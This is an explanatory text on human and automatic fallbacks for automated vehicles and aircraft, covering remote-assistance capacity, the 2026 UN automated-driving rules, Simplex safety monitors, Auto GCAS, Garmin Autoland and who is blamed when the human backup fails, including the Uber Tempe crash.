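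A ratio like this can work well on an ordinary day, because cars get into difficulty at different times, but it can fail badly when one event affects them all. If a city has 800 driverless cars and 20 remote assistants, and each assistant needs one minute to answer a request, the assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. If each car asks for help about once an hour, the assistants receive about 13 requests a minute and can keep up.

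Now suppose that the traffic lights fail and each car needs help after every 10 minutes of driving. If all 800 cars were moving, they would send 80 requests a minute. The queue grows until only 200 cars are still moving and requests have fallen to 20 a minute. The other 600 are stopped in the road, and each waits about 29 minutes for an answer.

| Imagined situation | Cars moving | Cars stopped | Wait for an answer |
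|---|---|---|---|
| 20 assistants, a request after every 10 minutes of driving | 200 | 600 | 29 min |
| 40 assistants, a request after every 10 minutes | 400 | 400 | 9 min |
| 20 assistants, a request after every 20 minutes | 400 | 400 | 19 min |
| 20 assistants, a request after every 40 minutes | about 780 | about 20 | little or none |

These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that requests arrive evenly, but they show how quickly spare capacity can run out. Doubling the staff would still leave half the fleet stopped. To avoid a queue, the company would need about 73 assistants, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

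Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests. It said it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was small, and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It was also giving its cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check in unusual conditions. The 7,000 successful crossings are encouraging, although Waymo does not say how many a person had confirmed.

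Where a car waits for help matters as much as how long it waits. A car stopped at a junction can hold up a whole street within minutes, but if it pulls over before asking for help, it can wait half an hour without causing much trouble. Waymo's order to pull over and park moved cars to better places to wait. A car could do this by itself if it received no answer within, say, 30 seconds and could find a free space.

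The connection between the cars and the staff can also become overloaded. In August 2023, about ten Cruise taxis stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic. The company blamed poor wireless connections, which it attributed to crowds at a music festival elsewhere in the city. Extra remote staff would have helped little if the cars could not reach them.

Herrmann argues that people who deal with many automated processes don't have the time or capacity to control each one continuously, so they should intervene only occasionally. The power cut shows that this depends heavily on the processes not all needing help at once. Before deciding how many remote staff it needs, a company should work out which single event could stop the most cars at once, such as a power cut, a flood or a faulty software update.

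### What the 2026 UN rules require

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted its first general rules for automated driving systems. They include UN Regulation No. 185, for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and a companion Global Technical Regulation that also covers countries that don't, such as the United States. The older Regulation No. 157 covers a narrower kind of system, automated lane keeping.

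The new rules distinguish driving features that rely on a *fallback user*, a person who must take over when asked, from features that don't. A system that relies on a fallback user must check that this person is ready before it hands over control, according to *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT. If no fallback user is available, or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a *mitigated risk condition*.

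This phrase replaces the familiar "minimal risk condition" and is a weaker claim. A car stopped in a live traffic lane with its hazard lights on poses less risk than one that keeps driving blindly, but few people would call the remaining risk minimal.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance on where the vehicle should stop. The driving performance requirements determine when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. Under the guidance, the vehicle should be at a complete standstill with its parking brake on, and possibly its hazard lights too. It might stop in its lane or on the hard shoulder, leave the motorway first, or drive to the nearest parking space, depending on the situation and what the system can still do.

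This flexibility is reasonable, because a car with a failed steering motor can't do everything a working car can. But it also means the term covers both a parked car and one stopped in the fast lane. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE proposed stricter wording for the guidance to make clear that a vehicle leaving the conditions it can handle must aim to stop in a safe place and obey the traffic rules, whether or not it has a fallback user.

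Another proposal would make the time-budget test a rule for the car. If too little time remains for the user to take over, the system would have to fall back to a mitigated risk condition instead of beginning to switch itself off. GlobalAutoRegs lists the proposal as a document from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group.

China has adopted similar requirements. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the country's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, published in July 2026, requires a Level 3 car to carry out a minimum risk manoeuvre if the fallback user fails to take over. The car must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre, which gives it a better chance of getting out of traffic. The standard will apply to new types of vehicle from July 2027 and to all types a year later.

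Regulation 157 sets fixed figures. For example, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to stop by itself. The 2026 rules depend less on tests of this kind. A Japanese official who helped lead the drafting told the forum that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring after sale (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). UN News (2026) reported that the vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and must store safety data for regulators.

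Such an approach can cover situations that no test designer thought of, but only if someone examines the manufacturer's argument critically. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, supported many features of the draft but told NHTSA that a comparison with a hypothetical careful driver needs objective criteria. It also wanted independent experts to check the safety argument, to keep the process from becoming a paperwork exercise. Before the Cruise crash, for example, an argument that cars should pull over after a collision could have looked convincing unless an examiner asked what happens when the software misjudges the collision.

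The monitoring may also miss some bad stops. Manufacturers have to report certain cases in which a vehicle needed to reach a mitigated risk condition and failed. But according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE observed in April 2026 that the draft did not require this kind of report when the vehicle stopped in an unsafe place or came into conflict with other road users on the way. A crash as serious as Cruise's should still be reported under the separate rules for safety-critical events, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction and blocks an ambulance might not be.

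American regulators do not have to adopt any of this. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country that has signed the underlying agreement decides through its own procedures how much of the Global Technical Regulation to adopt, and may decline if it gives its reasons. Consumer Reports asked NHTSA to make any American reporting rules more detailed than its current ones. Each incident report would state whether the system had asked a person to intervene, whether it had begun moving to a minimal risk condition, and whether remote staff had been involved. Companies would also have to disclose how many miles their cars had driven with the automation on, so that regulators could calculate how often incidents happen.

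## Can the system keep running or recover without a person?

A driverless car that parks itself after a fault still leaves its passengers at the roadside, and an aircraft cannot stop until it lands. For such cases, engineers try to build machines that keep running with reduced abilities or recover on their own.

Graceful degradation keeps part of the service going. If a delivery robot loses a side camera, it might continue at walking pace but stop crossing roads. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of research on making robots dependable, gives other examples, such as shrinking the robot's working area or letting it continue only under constant supervision. Automated recovery restores a safe or normal state. For example, a robot that drops a cup might find it and pick it up again. After a safe halt, the work usually waits for a person.

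Recovery can be partial. A robot may be able to stop safely but not resume its task. Gao and colleagues divide recovery into removing the immediate danger, restoring the conditions for finishing the task, and resuming it. If a person steps in front of a robot that is carrying a mug, the robot can remove the danger by setting the mug down on a table. Before it continues, it has to check that the way is clear, that the mug is stable and that it can still reach its goal.

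### A simple controller behind a complex one

The computer scientist Lui Sha described a general design for automated recovery, called *Simplex*, in a 2001 paper titled "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It has three parts:

1. A **complex controller** does the normal work. It performs well, but engineers can't prove that it is always safe.
2. A **monitor** checks whether the system would still be recoverable after the controller's next command.
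3. A **simple controller**, which engineers have verified, takes over before the system reaches a state it could not recover from.

Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes the result as a system with the safety of one algorithm and the features of another.

In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explains the idea with the example of sorting a list. Engineers have a slow sorting program they have proved correct and a fast one they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or delete any. A checker then goes through the list once to confirm it is in order. If the list is out of order or late, the slow program sorts it instead. The final list is always correct, whatever is wrong with the fast program. Sha points out that this would be true even if a person did the fast sorting.

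A steering command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's monitor therefore checks whether the simple controller could still stabilise the system after the command. It rejects any command that might lead to instability and allows the rest, including poor ones.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a simpler backup based on the control rules of the older 747. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the backup can handle.

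Two teams can each write a sophisticated controller, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Foo reports in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides on Sha's 2001 paper, that splitting the effort this way can make a system either more or less reliable. In Sha's analysis, a simple and reliable core matters more than variety.

The guarantee also requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple controller, and that the controller runs in time and keeps working despite every fault the designers assumed could occur.

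### How early must each fallback act?

The monitor has to know the last moment at which recovery is still possible. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, this is a short calculation. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop:

*20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres*

The car also covers 20 metres for every second that passes before the brakes come on.

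| Who brakes | Delay | Distance covered during the delay | Latest point to act or call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic monitor | 0.1 s | 2 m | 42 m from the obstacle |
| Person with an average response | 4.3 s | 86 m | 126 m |
| Slower person | 7 s | 140 m | 180 m |

The 4.3 seconds is roughly the average for the older drivers who were reading when their car signaled them to take over. By the earlier estimate, about 8% of such drivers would need more than 7 seconds.

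Suppose a broken-down lorry comes into view 100 metres ahead. The normal controller has almost three more seconds to change lanes before the monitor must brake. A person who is alerted immediately and takes 4.3 seconds to respond starts to brake 14 metres from the lorry and hits it at about 58 km/h.

Because the monitor can wait longer, it also avoids some unnecessary braking. A pedestrian who is in the road when the car is 126 metres away has often left it by the time the car is 42 metres away. A system that relies on a person has to alert that person before it is clear whether there is a problem.

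The monitor's calculation is reliable only if its assumptions are correct. If a wet road limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop. If the monitor triggers braking only when the obstacle is 42 metres away, the car will hit it at about 32 km/h. Designers can add a safety margin, but the car will then brake unnecessarily more often.

Simplex switches from one controller to another. A newer method, the *control barrier function*, adjusts the normal controller's commands instead. In the car example, the safety margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the 40 metres needed to stop. The designers might let this margin shrink by no more than half its current size per second. If *a* is the car's acceleration, the rule at 20 metres per second is:

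*20 + 4a ≤ 0.5 × (distance − 40)*

At 80 metres, the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. If it is still travelling at 20 metres per second at 60 metres, it must brake at 2.5 metres per second squared, half its maximum. Gao and colleagues explain that the filter picks the permitted command closest to the one the controller proposed. The car therefore slows earlier and more gently than it would with a last-moment switch.

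*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flight tests of such filters on an F-16 fighter jet. It notes that they can supervise either a human pilot or a flight controller too complex to verify.

### Auto GCAS takes over from the pilot

Sha counts people among the components that engineers can't verify. In his example, a hospital patient presses a button to get more morphine, and the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses it. Fighter pilots have a similar role in the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). The pilot is the complex controller, and the system takes over if the aircraft is about to hit the ground.

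Auto GCAS is meant to prevent *controlled flight into terrain*. Lyons, Ho and colleagues define this as a crash in which a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot did not notice the danger or could not avoid it in time. This may happen because a fighter pilot loses track of which way is up, concentrates too hard on a target, or passes out in a tight turn.

Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* explains that the system combines the aircraft's GPS position with a digital map of the terrain. It continually predicts the path the jet would follow if it pulled up immediately. When that path would pass too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up, and then returns control to the pilot.

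*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) lists the requirements in order of priority: "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would probably switch off a system that kept taking control.

Engineers call a needless or badly timed intervention a *nuisance*. According to *Nuisance-free Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design* (2025), they agree that a good intervention is "timely and aggressive", which in practice means a late, hard pull-up. Auto GCAS acts only after the point where a pilot would normally have pulled up. By then, a pilot deliberately flying through a valley will already have turned away from the hillside, so one who hasn't is probably unconscious, confused or looking elsewhere.

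*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) lists further requirements. The system must not start a recovery during landing or mid-air refuelling. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. The pilot can also start a recovery by hand, which helps a pilot who is awake but disoriented.

It took a lot of testing to get the timing right. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* describes more than 2,000 automatic recoveries during a 2010 test project, after which engineers adjusted the path predictions and height margins to protect the jet more often and reduce unnecessary interventions. A system can protect the aircraft well and still intervene too often. One ground-collision system protected the aircraft in 98.5% of simulated cases, but when researchers ran it on data from more than 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened unnecessarily on over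 30% of them, especially near airports.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the F-16 system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, which is probably a later count.

Some of these pilots could not have saved themselves. Popular Science describes two who passed out over Nevada about six months apart. Fighter Sweep describes a case in which the system began to pull a student pilot's jet out of its dive at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, about 1,200 km/h. It took just under 30 seconds to go from loss of control to full recovery. A jet in such a dive can fall from 17,000 feet to the ground in about 15 seconds, and most pilots who pass out need longer than that to recover.

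Counting a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. That judgement is easy when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, but harder when the pilot was only distracted and might have looked up in time. A count of saves also leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes of this kind, but that figure describes what the system should be able to do, and a list of saves can't confirm it.

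### Garmin Autoland's first emergency

Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot within seconds, whereas Garmin Autoland, a system for small aircraft, completes the flight. A passenger can start it with a button if the pilot collapses, and it starts by itself if the pilot stops responding or the cabin loses pressure. It chooses an airport, plans a route around high ground and bad weather, and broadcasts messages to air traffic control. It then lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

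The first reported use of Garmin's Autoland system in an emergency was on 20 December 2025. According to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025), a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin suddenly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically. It flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed it safely.

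Both pilots were conscious, although Autoland's radio messages announced "pilot incapacitation" and early news reports repeated this. Their employer, Buffalo River Aviation, said they chose to leave the system on while they watched it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud over mountains, with ice forming on the aircraft, and did not know why the pressure had failed. The company also mentioned the system's "all-or-nothing" design, which meant the pilots had to accept all of Autoland's actions or switch it off.

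The pilots had become the fallback for an automatic fallback. They were much better placed than most people in that role, because they already knew something was wrong and had little to do but watch.

Ryan's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* reports that the Federal Aviation Administration was investigating the flight. A reader who commented on the article criticised the crew's decision, arguing that the pilots could have descended much sooner over lower ground to the west. The reader said that Autoland instead held the unpressurised aircraft at 18,000 feet for ten minutes while it crossed the mountains. Nobody has publicly confirmed those figures, but they raise a fair question about whether Autoland's route was good for a loss of pressure or only acceptable.

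More than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland by October 2026, according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) reports only one recorded use outside testing.

One success is very little evidence of reliability. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the highest failure rate that is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with *n* independent trials and no failures:

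*1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

The formula gives 5.8% for 50 trials and 95% for a single trial. The Colorado landing shows that Autoland can work in a real emergency, but estimating how often it works requires tests.

### Does graceful degradation hide the fault?

Bainbridge rejected graceful degradation as a goal for computers and wrote that "automatic systems should fail obviously". If a machine gets worse gradually, there may be no clear moment when its operator notices a fault.

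A machine can keep running and still make the fault obvious if it degrades in clear steps and signals each one. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends that a degraded mode have explicit limits, so that nobody mistakes it for slightly worse normal operation. The delivery robot with the broken camera could flash a light, notify its owner that it can no longer cross roads, and refuse any trip that requires crossing one. Someone still has to understand the message. On Air France 447, the display listed the change of control mode, but the pilot may not have realised what it meant.

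Gradual faults are harder to deal with, because a drifting sensor can give plausible readings for months. Bainbridge suggested that automatic controls also check for unusual changes in the quantities they control. The survey adds other signs, such as a robot repeatedly changing its plans or needing help more and more often.

Simplex can hide faults too. Suppose the monitor in the braking example used to step in once a month and now steps in every day. The car stops safely each time, so its passengers may notice only a hard stop, even though the main controller is deteriorating. The remedy is to report successful rescues as well as failures. Auto GCAS, for example, has to record data about every recovery and tell the pilot when one begins and ends.

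### What if the sensors are wrong?

An automatic fallback that relies on a faulty sensor can cause the accident it is supposed to prevent, as MCAS did on the 737 MAX. Sha's proof for the sorting program does not have this problem because the checker can check the whole list, whereas a car's monitor has only the sensor readings. If the monitor and the main controller use the same distance sensor, and it reads 80 metres when the true distance is 40, neither will brake in time.

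Separate sensors help, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that they may share a clock, a power supply or a processor, so one fault can affect them all. Gao and colleagues recommend checking how old each measurement is as well as whether it looks plausible, since a correct reading from two seconds ago may be dangerously out of date. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would by then be 40 metres from its measured position.

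The requirements for Auto GCAS forbid an automatic recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed. This is reasonable because a pilot is normally awake and flying well, so doing nothing is usually safe. In a driverless car, nobody would be in control if the fallback switched itself off, so the designers need another fallback. The rule also works only for faults that the system can detect, and every component may appear healthy even if the terrain map gives the wrong height for a ridge.

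### Fallback ladders and failures nobody foresaw

Designers can arrange fallback responses in an ordered list, called a *fallback ladder*. Gao and colleagues give a sequence for robots: adjust the command, slow down under control, apply a separate brake, or cut the power. The robot should use the best response that does not depend on the broken part. The order varies by machine. For example, an arm holding a heavy load may drop it if the power goes off, so it would need a brake that holds the load without power.

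A robot can also try again, but *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends limiting repeated attempts because they add wear, delay and physical contact. Repeated attempts can also overload other systems, as the lease renewals did in the AWS outage.

Repeated failure is also evidence about the cause. Suppose a robot fails to pick up a cup. In 80% of such cases it was unlucky, and each new attempt has a 70% chance of success. In the other 20% the gripper is broken and no attempt will succeed. If three more attempts fail, the probability that the gripper is broken has risen from 20% to about 90%:

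*0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³) ≈ 0.90*

A fourth attempt would then have only about a 7% chance of success, so the robot should try something else or ask for help.

Restarting the software does not always help. When a robot restarts from its saved records, they may still show it holding a cup that has since slipped out of its gripper. Gao and colleagues say the robot needs fresh observations before it reuses an old plan.

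All these methods face the objection that designers can prepare only for failures they have thought of, though it applies only partly to Simplex. Its monitor can catch a dangerous command from the complex controller whatever the cause, including errors that nobody imagined. But the designers must have described the danger correctly. A monitor that measured only the distance to the next obstacle ahead would have let the Cruise taxi pull over, because the woman was underneath it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists faults outside the known categories, and faults that occur together, as an open research problem.

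Problems the machine can't handle still go to a person. According to the survey, people are too slow to respond to many collisions and losses of balance, but are better suited to handling unclear situations and choosing how to recover when there is time. Gao and colleagues add that if a handover would take longer than the remaining safety margin, the robot needs a safe way to wait.

A machine can also learn when to call a person for help. Gao and colleagues describe ThriftyDAgger, a method that calls a person when a situation is unfamiliar or the robot seems likely to fail. In an experiment, ten people played a memory game while supervising simulated robots that were inserting pegs. Both the robots and the people did better than with the next-best methods. But the system estimated the risk of failing the task, not of hurting someone, and a misplaced peg doesn't need immediate attention.

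As automatic recovery improves, the people who back it up get fewer calls, but a larger share of those calls concern problems that no designer foresaw, which is Bainbridge's irony again. Automatic recovery can still make their job easier if it leaves the machine stable and gives them a clear account of what it has already tried.

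## Who is blamed when the human backup fails?

Automatic systems tend to leave people with the problems designers could not solve, often at short notice. When the person fails and somebody is hurt, investigators, prosecutors and juries must decide how much of the harm was that person's fault. Critics of human fallbacks think the person usually gets too much of the blame.

### Elish's moral crumple zone

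The best-known version of this criticism is *Moral Crumple Zones*, by the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019). It describes systems in which many people share control. Designers choose what the displays show, managers decide on staffing and maintenance, regulators decide what to certify, and software does most of the moment-to-moment work. The operator has limited control over the result but takes most of the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology.

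An operator is in a moral crumple zone only if they had little control and get more of the blame than that control justifies. The definition excludes an operator who is blamed for an accident they could easily have prevented.

The pilot or operator can end up blamed without anyone planning it. Elish's best example is how regulators certify autopilots. They count an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If a handover goes badly and the aircraft crashes, the autopilot may still have met its standard, so the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have malfunctioned. American rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for operating the aircraft, and courts have upheld this even though computers now do much of the flying.

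Elish supports her argument with press coverage of two accidents. Less than two weeks after Three Mile Island, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error. A later Associated Press story began with the operators' mistakes and mentioned poor control room design only at the end. In 2012, CNN's report on Air France 447 concentrated on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening. It explained only in its second half that Airbus already knew the speed probes had an icing problem and had begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft.

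These examples show how some prominent news stories ranked the causes, which matters because many people read little more than the headline. They don't show how often operators are blamed unfairly, because Elish chose the cases herself and did not count articles. A headline about human error may be accurate. Official investigators of both accidents found that the crew's actions made a large difference, and Elish accepts that the Air France pilots had enough information to react. To show that the blame was out of proportion, she would need an independent way to judge how much blame each party deserved. She says her article is about cultural perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not legal liability.

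Elish does give a counterexample, a computerised radiation machine called the Therac-25 that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. A *New York Times* headline blamed a "Computer Mistake". Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could also tell that the machine had malfunctioned only when patients complained of pain. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly when an accident becomes news immediately and the operator seems to have had a chance to prevent it.

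### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the car. It was the first time an automated car had killed a pedestrian. Soon afterwards, Tempe's police chief told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault, but that she would not rule out charges against the employee.

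The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives a much fuller account. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software. It was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour at night, on a road with street lights but no pedestrian crossing at that point.

| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
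| 5.6 s | The radar detects Herzberg. The software classifies her as a vehicle that is not in the car's path. |
| 5.2–2.7 s | The lidar, a laser sensor, detects her too. The software switches several times between "vehicle" and "other", and predicts that she will either stay still or travel along the next lane. |
| 2.6 s | The software reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path. |
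| 1.5 s | It changes the label back to "other". She is now partly in the car's lane, and the car plans to steer around her. |
| 1.2 s | The label is "bicycle" again, and she is directly in the car's path. There is no longer room to steer around her. The software begins a one-second delay before any emergency braking. |
| 0.2 s | The delay ends. The car sounds an alert and begins to slow down gently. |
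| 0.02 s | The operator starts to steer. |
| 0 s | The car hits Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator brakes 0.7 seconds later. |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing the road outside marked crossings. Each time it reclassified her, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as a new object even though she had been walking steadily across the road.

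Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms. During that second, the software could check whether the danger was real, or the operator could take over. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. In Tempe it was too late for that, so the car did not brake hard to reduce the speed of the impact.

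The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber's system turned both off whenever it was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and might interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But a British research centre repeated the test on a closed track with a dummy, and the standard car either stopped in time or hit the dummy much more slowly.

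Uber was therefore relying on the operator in the emergencies where its own software held back. The operator was watching her phone, which had been streaming a television programme for the whole drive. She was looking down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving, including from 6 seconds before the impact until about 1 second before. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but the tablet's records show no activity at that time.

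#### Could an attentive operator have stopped the car?

The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before the impact, about 243 feet from the place where it hit Herzberg. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of leaving the bend would have stopped in time. This seems cautious. At 0.92 times the acceleration of gravity, which police tests showed the car could manage, it needed only about 70 feet to stop from 44 mph. At its actual speed of about 66 feet per second, it would have taken this long to reach the last point for braking:

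*(243 − 70) / 66 ≈ 2.6 seconds*

In manufacturers' reports of takeovers, trained test drivers responded in 1.14 seconds on average, so an attentive operator would probably have saved Herzberg's life. The NTSB reached much the same conclusion.

But an attentive operator would have had a harder decision than an ordinary driver. Uber expected its operators to take over only in real emergencies, so a person who saw Herzberg might have waited a moment for the car to brake by itself. Waiting one second would have used up much of the margin for avoiding the crash.

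#### What Uber had done to keep operators attentive

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people per car. The change may have affected the operator's workload, and it also removed a colleague who would have noticed an operator watching television.

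Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors seldom checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, and dismissed nine of them. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash, although she had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. Uber's self-driving division also had no formal safety plan and no safety department.

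The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and failure to guard against inattention as contributing causes, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lack of oversight. The board does not assign legal blame, and its reports can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages.

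### Was the Uber operator in a moral crumple zone?

In March 2019 a county prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The company had already settled privately with members of Herzberg's family. In 2020, however, a grand jury charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

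Elish published her article before most of this happened, and the outcome fits her prediction that criminal responsibility would fall on the person in the car. Her first condition fits less well, because the operator had more control than the term suggests. The operator had a steering wheel, a brake pedal, a clear view and probably enough time. The programme was already playing when the car left the garage, so she hadn't simply let her mind wander after a long, uneventful drive. It is reasonable to blame her for that.

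Uber's decisions also deserve blame. If it had kept Volvo's automatic braking switched on, Herzberg would probably have survived even though the operator was watching television. A second operator or regular checks of the recordings might also have prevented the crash. Uber's managers had weeks or months to think about these choices, whereas the operator had seconds to respond to the emergency. The NTSB pointed out that people are consistently poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, so the company should have expected some of its operators to stop watching the road.

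The operator was therefore at fault, but so were others. It is usually easier to prove that one person broke the law by watching a phone than that a company committed a crime through many separate decisions, so the contrast between the two criminal cases doesn't prove that prosecutors misjudged who had control. Uber also faced consequences outside the criminal courts. It stopped testing on public roads for nine months, and Arizona suspended its permission to test there.

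Elish describes another way that people outside a company may take the blame for it. Google used to publish reports of its self-driving cars' crashes, and attributed almost all of them to other drivers. Many were rear-end collisions, and Elish suggests that the cars may have driven in ways that surprised the people behind them. Uber's records show a similar pattern. Its self-driving cars had 37 crashes and incidents before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them somebody drove into the back of the test car. The driver behind is usually legally at fault, but we can't tell whether the cars' behaviour contributed without a comparison with human drivers on the same roads.

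### Experiments on blame

Psychologists can test how people assign blame by changing one detail of an invented accident at a time. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) described cars with a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a person or a machine. The backup's job was to watch the main driver and correct any mistake.

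In one story, the main driver stayed on a course that would kill a pedestrian, and the backup did nothing. In another, the main driver was on a safe course until the backup wrongly steered into a pedestrian. Participants rated how much each driver was to blame and how much each had caused the death, both on 100-point scales. The researchers combined the two ratings.

An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives the average ratings from the first study, which had 786 American participants. When both drivers failed to act, the results were:

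| Who was driving | Main driver's rating | Backup's rating |
|---|---|---|
| A person, with a person as backup | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| A machine, with a machine as backup | 67.5 | 68.5 |
| A machine, with a person as backup | 57.2 | 72.7 |
| A person, with a machine as backup | 77.7 | 53.5 |

A machine that shared the car with a person got 10 to 15 points less blame than one that shared it with another machine, for the same mistake. This did not happen when only the backup made a mistake. A backup machine that wrongly overrode a person's safe course and steered into a pedestrian scored 83.9 for blame, and a backup person who did the same when a machine was the main driver scored 86.9.

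These figures support only half of Elish's metaphor. Adding a human backup protected the machine from blame, but the backup did not absorb that blame. The backup's blame score was 72.7 when a machine was driving and 74.0 when a person was driving, so the total amount of blame went down.

The size of the effect also varied widely. When both drivers failed to act, people scored about 17 points higher than machines in the first two studies and about 11 points higher in the fourth. In the third, where the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five, the difference was less than 4 points. It was only 2.6 points in the fifth study, the largest, with 2,000 participants. People scored higher than machines in all five studies, so the effect is probably real, but it may be small.

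The scale may also measure something broader than moral blame, and a rating of about 30 may mean little more than some connection with the accident. In the second study, a person riding in a fully automated car, with no role in driving it, scored 32.6 when the car failed to avoid a pedestrian. The maker of an ordinary car scored 36.3 when its human driver failed to do so.

#### Do people excuse a driver who could not have reacted?

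The stories in these experiments did not say that the human backup was unable to respond, so they can't test Elish's claim that people blame operators who had little control. Researchers at Delft University of Technology came closer to testing this in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (2022), which examined whether people consider a driver's ability to take over when they assign responsibility. Participants recognised that automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver more than the car or its manufacturer.

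This is the best experimental support for the moral crumple zone. The participants may have held the driver responsible for an earlier choice, such as turning the automation on or looking away. That would be reasonable if the driver knew the risk, but much less so if the manufacturer had told drivers they could look away.

Other researchers have found the opposite pattern when either a person or a machine drives alone. In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (2021), Franklin, Awad and Lagnado asked people to judge mistakes by automated cars and by human drivers. Participants considered how difficult the situation was, but still blamed the automated cars more. So people don't generally excuse machines, but they seem to become more lenient toward them when there is also a person to blame.

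*Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) summarises research in which people held the occupants of fully automated cars partly responsible because they should have foreseen possible harm. It also cites an analysis of social media comments about crashes, in which people blamed the drivers, the automated systems and the publicity for the vehicles.

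People who read a short scenario online also have much less information than a jury. Awad and colleagues predicted that juries would tend to let car manufacturers off when both the driver and the car made mistakes. A federal jury later heard such a case against Tesla.

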